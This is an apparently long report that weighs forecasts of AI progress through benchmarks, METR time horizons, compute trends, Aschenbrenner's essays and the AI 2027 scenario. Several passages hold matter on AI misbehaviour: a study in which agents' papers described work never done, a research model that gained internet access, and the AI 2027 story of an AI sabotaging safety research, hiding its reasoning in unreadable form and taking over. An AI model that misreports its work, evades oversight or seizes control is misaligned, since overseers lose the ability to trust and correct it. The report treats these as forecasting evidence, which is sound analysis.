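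A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months on paid client work would be surprising if training on checkable tasks produced only narrow skills. It could still be consistent with Ruthenis's view, because developers may have trained their models directly on many more kinds of office and design work. Scores would then rise without any skill carrying over from math or code. The index doesn't show whether the gains came from direct training or from skills carrying over. The difference hardly matters to an employer, but it matters to a forecaster because direct training has to be repeated for every new kind of work.

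Freelance projects also have a client who has already decided what to make, and the best agent still fell short on nearly six in ten of them.

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, bears on the claim that AI skills come in isolated patches. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

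The best models do sometimes solve a problem and fail a close variant of it, as Ruthenis described. But they handled most families of related questions consistently, even though Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Their competence was much more even than a scatter of isolated successes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests a specific weakness more than a general inability to transfer skills.

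The exam's questions all have checkable answers, so it can't measure performance on open-ended tasks. It is relevant to the low case because it bears on reliability. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its errors, would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. Agents that catch their own errors do better, but errors are harder to recognize in open-ended work.

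### Tests of open-ended research

The results for research are much worse than those for freelance work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work on the conference's six-point scale. One agent's paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

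The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents also began with hypotheses similar to the human authors' first ideas.

The agents lacked judgment about those ideas. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they knew their papers fell short of their own standard.

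Each agent could ask other AI systems to review its drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but they listed serious and minor ones together. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The reviews matter for the low case because they suggest a partial way around the shortage of automatic checks for open-ended research. If AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, developers can reward models for producing it, much as they now reward correct proofs. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

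Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and developers have since released stronger models. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model.

A larger test covered the natural sciences as well. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished directions for follow-up research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met every condition, though that is a demanding standard. The more serious problem was that 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant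 misreporting of this kind, so it may depend on the setup or the model.

Agents do better when someone else sets the goal. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to build the best AI model they can for each of 21 tasks. Stronger agents reliably got better results with more money, and in 28% of attempts agents trained new parts for an existing model or trained a new one from scratch. The agents choose the data, design and training method, but they have the criteria for judging the finished model. In the two research tests, they also had to work out what would count as an answer.

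OpenAI's records of its own work show that checkability doesn't fully explain which tasks AI agents can complete. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Code is usually easier to check than a judgment about whether training is going well, so if checkability alone determined success, the agents would have done better at the coding tasks. Difficulty, missing context and the size of the existing code probably matter too.

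### Fast capability, slow effects

Several of the researchers behind the NeurIPS experiment hold a view that people often mistake for a low case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society, and they rejected the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they wrote that readers who had moved toward their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

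Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they expect society to change slowly, because people and organizations take time to adapt. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a reason to ask how testing could become faster, and they criticize people who would protect existing institutions from any disruption.

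In terms of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues separate, Kapoor and colleagues predict fast progress in capability and slow social change, so their forecast belongs in the middle case or above. A security agency that treated it as a low case would prepare for weak AI systems, but the forecast describes strong ones spreading through institutions that have not yet adjusted. Kapoor and colleagues want much more work on society's resilience to AI risks.

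Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Someone arguing for the low case could use the same evidence, but to conclude that progress will slow, they would also have to assume that the gap will hold back AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to keep testing for it.

### Why Patel changed sides

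Patel argued for about a year and a half that AI models' lack of basic learning abilities limited their usefulness. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The speed of progress in math was a major reason. Patel also cites METR, whose evaluators spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development.

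Patel mainly argues that AI research suits current systems even better than math does. Mathematicians value a new theory more than the answer to one more conjecture, so a system that can't invent theories is seriously limited in math. AI companies mainly want more efficient training or more capable models, and they can measure both. A system that tries thousands of variations and combines ideas from many fields could find a great deal without starting from a profound question.

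In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel accepts much of the bear case, saying that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor. Patel no longer thinks these weaknesses support the low case, because if AI becomes good at the narrow job of AI research, it can find the methods that make later systems good at everything else.

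The disagreement is then about whether AI research can be checked. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that researchers first have to define a measure that models can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures already exist. The most basic is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others could include how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that successful methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and later found that it was also good at generating images.

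Ruthenis had already accepted that loss would keep falling, but doubted that lower loss would mean greater usefulness. Patel's examples weaken this doubt, since methods developed for narrow purposes did become broadly useful. But people selected and developed those methods, often over several years, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed at this kind of selection. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified measures. If it depends mostly on improving such measures, their results are weak support for the low case.

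### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress could slow even if AI skills transfer well. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement may take more work. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

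Chips nevertheless kept improving at a fairly steady rate for decades, because companies kept adding researchers. When ideas get harder to find, progress slows only if research effort grows too slowly to compensate. Suppose each doubling of some measure of AI capability takes 50% more research than the one before. If monthly research also grows by 50% from one doubling to the next, the doubling time stays the same. If it grows by only 20%, each doubling takes 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as long as the last. After four such steps, a doubling takes about 2.4 times as long as it did at the start. The 25% increase at each step is close to the 30% in the OECD's "slows" scenario.

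Past efficiency gains in AI don't show whether new ideas are getting harder to find, because the number of AI researchers and their funding were growing too. That growth could have kept progress steady even as ideas became harder to find.

Patel offers some evidence that useful ideas remain plentiful. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that someone could have invented the transformer in 2015 rather than 2017, since many researchers had already identified attention, its key ingredient. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better methods of filtering text and generating artificial text. That looks like steady work by machine-learning researchers, which AI might well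 take over, though we can't tell from seven years of improvements how many are left.

If new ideas become harder to find, AI agents could compensate by adding a huge amount of research effort, provided they can find new ideas themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this at the research group Epoch AI. They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Matching one particularly successful paper is a hard test, and most human researchers might fail it too. Still, agents that run experiments well but rarely find new techniques would compensate less than one would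 expect from their numbers.

### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also hold capability back deliberately, and OpenAI did so briefly twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pauses show that a leading company will stop work after a safety problem, but together they lasted less than a month, which is much too short to move AI from one tier to another.

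A repeated delay would have a larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to check the model for dangerous behavior.

How much the wait would slow progress depends on how fast AI is already improving. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, each cycle would take eight or nine months, and progress would run at two-thirds to three-quarters of its earlier pace. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. But if AI were doing most of the research and a new generation took only one month, the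 same wait would stretch the cycle to three or four months. Amodei's proposal would therefore slow progress much more in the high case than in the middle one, and on its own it would not produce a stall.

Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel, 2026), he argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China could steal the most advanced system, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models becoming dangerous. Without any slowdown, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

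Ruthenis expected progress to disappoint whatever companies did, whereas Christiano wants companies to hold back because progress may not disappoint. Evidence of rapid progress makes a technical stall less likely, but it may also alarm governments and companies enough to make them slow it down. Forecasters therefore can't assume that such evidence lowers the overall chance of the low case.

To produce a low case, an intervention has to slow the development of the most capable systems, not just their release. If only some developers stop, the others can keep building more capable systems. A lasting slowdown would need rules that cover every leading developer and some way to check what they are training.

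## The middle case: current trends continue

The middle case assumes that AI capability keeps improving about as fast as it has in recent years. Forecasters often treat it as the default because anyone who predicts a stall or an acceleration has to explain what will cause it.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, sets out the usual procedure, which is to measure how fast something has grown, look into the causes, and assume that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Applied to training compute in 2020, this procedure would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Even the invention of the transformer didn't disrupt the trend in compute, so Epoch AI doubts that another new algorithm will do so within five years.

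Forecasters extrapolate both inputs, such as compute, money, data and electricity, and results, such as benchmark scores and time horizons. To predict results from inputs, they have to assume that more inputs will keep producing better results. Epoch AI argues that this usually holds once models have started to improve at a task. Before then, forecasters have no trend to extend. In 2025, one of Epoch AI's examples of a task without a trend was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. Its researchers thought AI might plausibly do this before 2030 but couldn't say when. About a year later, an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Epoch AI therefore presents its extrapolations as a minimum for what AI will be able to do, and it doesn't use them to predict when general intelligence will arrive.

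### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters of very capable AI rely heavily on METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced the measure, uses 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

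To find these times, METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The researchers themselves estimated the lengths of 21 tasks.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if it reached a score representing human performance, and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results to find the 50% point. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes.

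Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, which on this scale means a constant doubling time. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). If the line continued, horizons would pass a month of work, which they counted as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

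The researchers trust the slope of the line more than any single point on it. If their tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by adding the uncertainty in human completion times to the analysis. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

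A horizon also depends on whose completion times are used to calculate it. When METR tried the method on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. A company whose engineers know their software well should therefore expect AI to replace much less of their time than the published horizons suggest.

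The forecast also depends on how reliable AI must be. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were a quarter to a sixth as long as at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same rate. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI will complete a task 80% of the time about two doublings after it completes it 50% of the time. That delay is 14 months if horizons double every seven months.

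### The November 2026 results

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do nearly all of the old ones. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are also hard to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

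Comparing results from different tasks adds another uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on the old tasks in late 2025. Going from five hours to 27 within a year would mean doubling roughly every five months, slower than METR's new estimate. Changing the tasks can shift the horizons, so neither figure is necessarily wrong, but forecasters shouldn't combine the two series.

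METR's update also included work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance in one test, which involved scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore can't be generalized to research or office work. Transfer to open-ended tasks is so important to the low case for the same reasons.

Even within software, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although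 both are tenfold increases. Progress would have looked faster than it really was while horizons were between two and 30 minutes. But today's horizons are far beyond 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain why they are still growing so fast.

### The trend depends on the period

A forecaster who extends "the current trend" has to decide when it began, and the doubling time has become shorter with each new period.

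| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | About 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| Reported in November 2026 | About 110 days | Kinniment and colleagues |

The two middle estimates come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

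The choice greatly changes the forecast for the end of 2030. Someone fitting the middle case in March 2025 would have started at one hour, doubled it every seven months, and predicted a horizon of about 930 hours, or five and a half months of full-time work. Someone fitting it in November 2026 would start at 27 hours, double it every 3.6 months, and predict well over 300,000 hours, or more than 150 years of full-time work.

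Most of the gap comes from the shorter doubling time. With the new starting point and the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about 3,500 hours, nearly four times the 2025 forecast. The shorter doubling time multiplies that by roughly a hundred. It's also unclear what a 150-year task would be, since people divide work of that size among many workers. This is partly why the OECD stops reporting horizons at one month.

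The dates of nearer milestones depend less on the doubling time. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon passes a month of work around September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and around the middle of 2028 if it doubles every seven. The two trends therefore lead to similar conclusions for a company planning two years ahead, but to different ones for a government planning for 2030.

Very short periods give even more extreme results. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if horizons doubled every month from 87 hours, they would reach 11,136 hours by the end of the year, or more than five years of full-time work. The post called this unlikely. By late November, the best public models had reached only 27 hours on METR's new tasks.

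The best reason to fit the trend to a recent period is that training methods have changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and that time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. A line fitted to 2019–2025 averages the slower and faster periods together. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks that are harder to check.

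The recent speed-up may also be temporary. Developers at first spent little of their compute on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute budgets. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, the compute spent on it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. A forecaster who thinks this explains the recent trend should expect the doubling time to lengthen again.

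Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that explanation is at least incomplete. They cover pretraining loss, which is a model's loss before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast, so something other than reinforcement learning must have improved. But the data include only 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code, and the fast period is less than a year long, so a forecast based on it would have the same weakness as the one-month doubling.

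METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined AI's contribution to AI research. If that contribution caused the recent trend, a forecast that extends the trend already includes part of what the high case predicts.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

A trend in capability lasts only if whatever drives it lasts, so Epoch AI also projected the inputs to 2030.

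| Input | Growth per year | Around 2030, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4 to 5 times | 10²⁹ operations, about 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2 to 3 times | Billions of dollars, using hardware worth about $200 billion |
| Training data | 2.7 times | More than all the public text people have written |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |

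Epoch AI concluded that none of these inputs was clearly an obstacle before 2030. Its earlier analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, similarly found that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be possible by then. In that analysis, Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

Only the largest power plants produce ten gigawatts. Developers can partly get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, and by building gas generators or solar plants with batteries that don't need a grid connection. Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI data centers in the US will grow from a baseline of 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. At that level, one 10-gigawatt run would use up to a fifth of the country's AI capacity.

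Data could run short, because people won't write public text 2.7 times as fast each year. Epoch AI estimates that developers could exhaust the existing stock before 2030, possibly before 2027. Developers can add images, video and audio, or have models generate training data. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens (pieces of text) of human-made problems to generate trillions of tokens of reasoning. Generating data works best where software can check the answers, and a model may fail to produce examples of abilities it doesn't yet have.

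Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty. Companies will pay for larger training runs only if they expect enough revenue, and in 2025 revenues at leading AI companies were growing about threefold a year. A recession, regulation or disappointing models could slow that growth well before electricity supply became a limit.

The data from 2026 mostly agree with the projections. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

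In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the supply of compute. If companies have to choose between serving customers and training new models, they may favor customers, who bring in money sooner. Better efficiency relieves some of the pressure, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing power grew 2.6 times.

### Why the growth can't last much beyond 2030

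Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. Compute per run was growing 4 to 5 times a year and installed capacity 2.3 times, so the share was roughly doubling each year. At that rate, it would reach 100% around early 2031. After that, training runs could outgrow the chip supply only by taking longer. Developers have good reason to avoid very long runs, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first.

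Spending runs into a limit even sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If that spending quadrupled every year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of US economic output. One company's spending can't keep growing that fast all the way to 2030, however the technology develops.

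Communication between chips sets a more distant limit. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, and the delays add up as runs get larger. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations with current equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030, growing 4 to 5 times a year, would reach the lower figure in about two years and the higher one in about four and a half. New network designs could raise the cap.

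Under these limits, compute keeps growing after 2031 but more slowly, perhaps only as fast as manufacturers can build chips and utilities can supply power.

### If compute slows, does capability slow too?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how far a slowdown in compute would carry over to time horizons. They start by assuming that the horizon depends on how much compute goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it:

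Y = k × (A × C)^γ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, k is a constant, and γ controls how much the horizon grows when A or C does.

They then assume that researchers improve A by running experiments, which also use compute. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, so efficiency keeps growing steadily only if experimental compute keeps growing. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, it follows that

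growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth here means growth in the logarithm, so going from fourfold to twofold a year counts as halving it. In that case, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the model predicts, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest AI models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

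One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend simply continued. The delay for 80% success is seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach it comes after the slowdown.

The results since then fit the model poorly. In the data behind the model, OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. For compute alone to explain the drop in the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 3.6, compute growth would have had to rise to about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's spending figures for 2026 imply much slower growth, even allowing for cheaper chips. The model might still describe the long run if reinforcement learning brought a one-time gain. But it assumes that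 AI systems can't speed up algorithmic research without more compute, so it can't be used to argue against the high case.

### Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. These figures make the size of training runs look less important.

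Epoch AI projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times the 2025 level, which implies that the largest models of 2025 used about 10²⁶. On that trend, the largest run of 2026 would have used at least 4 × 10²⁶. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used less than a quarter of that amount. A forecaster looking only at training compute would have expected them to be no better than the leading models of 2025.

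Overestimating the compute a model used also leads forecasters to credit compute with gains that came from better algorithms or data. They then expect too large a slowdown when training runs grow more slowly.

The size of the slowdown would depend on which inputs algorithmic progress requires. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data. If compute and data stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to between 4.5 and 6 months, which is still shorter than the original trend's seven months.

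Algorithms may not keep improving at that pace, however, if researchers need ever more compute to find better ones. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it grew rapidly even while many of its training runs stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Much of that compute serves customers, but researchers use some of it for the experiments behind better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would eventually stop growing if all compute growth stopped. Kaplan's figures show that a forecast can't rest on the size of training runs alone, but progress may still depend on more compute for research.

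Pretraining loss avoids part of the problem because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Kaplan considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later, which can be a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

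## The high or "bull" case: AI takes over AI research

Forecasters who hold the high case expect progress to speed up because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. They argue in four steps:

1. AI automates coding, which takes up much of AI researchers' time.
2. AI learns the rest of the job, including how to choose experiments.
3. Companies run hundreds of thousands of copies of these systems, so research speeds up.
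4. The faster research produces systems that surpass experts in every field.

The argument can fail at any step. AI might write all the code but choose experiments badly, as the agents in the NeurIPS test did. It might do all the research but still have to wait for compute. The speed-up might also fail to sustain itself if new ideas get harder to find too quickly.

### Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude

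Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might well be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

He reached that date by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Compute was growing roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Algorithms were improving at about the same rate, so developers needed about a third as much compute each year to get the same result. Because the two gains multiply, he could add their orders of magnitude.

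| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | Following four years (to the end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027.

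Aschenbrenner then added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means bringing out abilities models already have by letting them reason, use tools and work on a task for a long time. For example, a model does worse on a math problem if it has to answer instantly than if it can work through it in steps. He thought unhobbling would turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion is less precise than the count of orders of magnitude behind it. The low and high totals for 2027 differ by a factor of 1,000, and equal numbers of orders of magnitude may not bring equal gains in ability. The total could still be right even if its parts are wrong. Kaplan's figures suggest that compute contributed less to the leading models of 2026, and algorithms more, than Aschenbrenner expected.

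The rest of his argument is about what happens once AI can do AI research. He estimated that companies could then run enough AI to match 100 million human researchers. Algorithms that improve by half an order of magnitude a year take ten years to gain five orders of magnitude, and he thought automated researchers might achieve that gain in a year or less. He saw limited compute for experiments as the main obstacle, but expected automated researchers to use it more efficiently than people do.

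### AI 2027, month by month

In April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project turned the argument into a detailed story, *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can speed up the company's own research.

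| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress (humans alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
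| August 2027 | AI dominates the research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 |

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. When algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast, close to the fivefold speed-up they give.

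In the story, automating coding has a limited effect on its own. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each at 30 times human speed, which is equivalent to 1.5 million top programmers. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because experiments still need compute and Agent-3 lacks "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

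The larger speed-ups depend on teaching AI that judgment. OpenBrain's automated coders build training environments in which thousands of copies work on research problems together and get higher scores for more impressive results. This works only if something can score research reliably, and AI 2027 assumes that models will be good enough judges by early 2027. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish whether AI reviewers can score research reliably, so this is one of the scenario's less certain steps.

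In this scenario, superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. Most of the progress from AI as capable as a good research engineer to superintelligence happens that year. The authors thought this progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Another development matters mainly for safety. Models that reason in text write it in small pieces, each carrying only about 17 bits of information. From March 2027, OpenBrain's models instead pass long lists of numbers back to themselves. These lists can carry over 1,000 times as much information, but people can't read them. AI 2027 says that if the systems that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, harmful goals would be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and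 more optimistic".

### The race and the slowdown

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, so China's leading developer stays only a few months behind. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of executives and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to stop using it in the other.

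In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals rather than OpenBrain's. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice, and by the end of 2028 AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese systems then arrange for a joint successor that each government believes is on its side. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its expansion.

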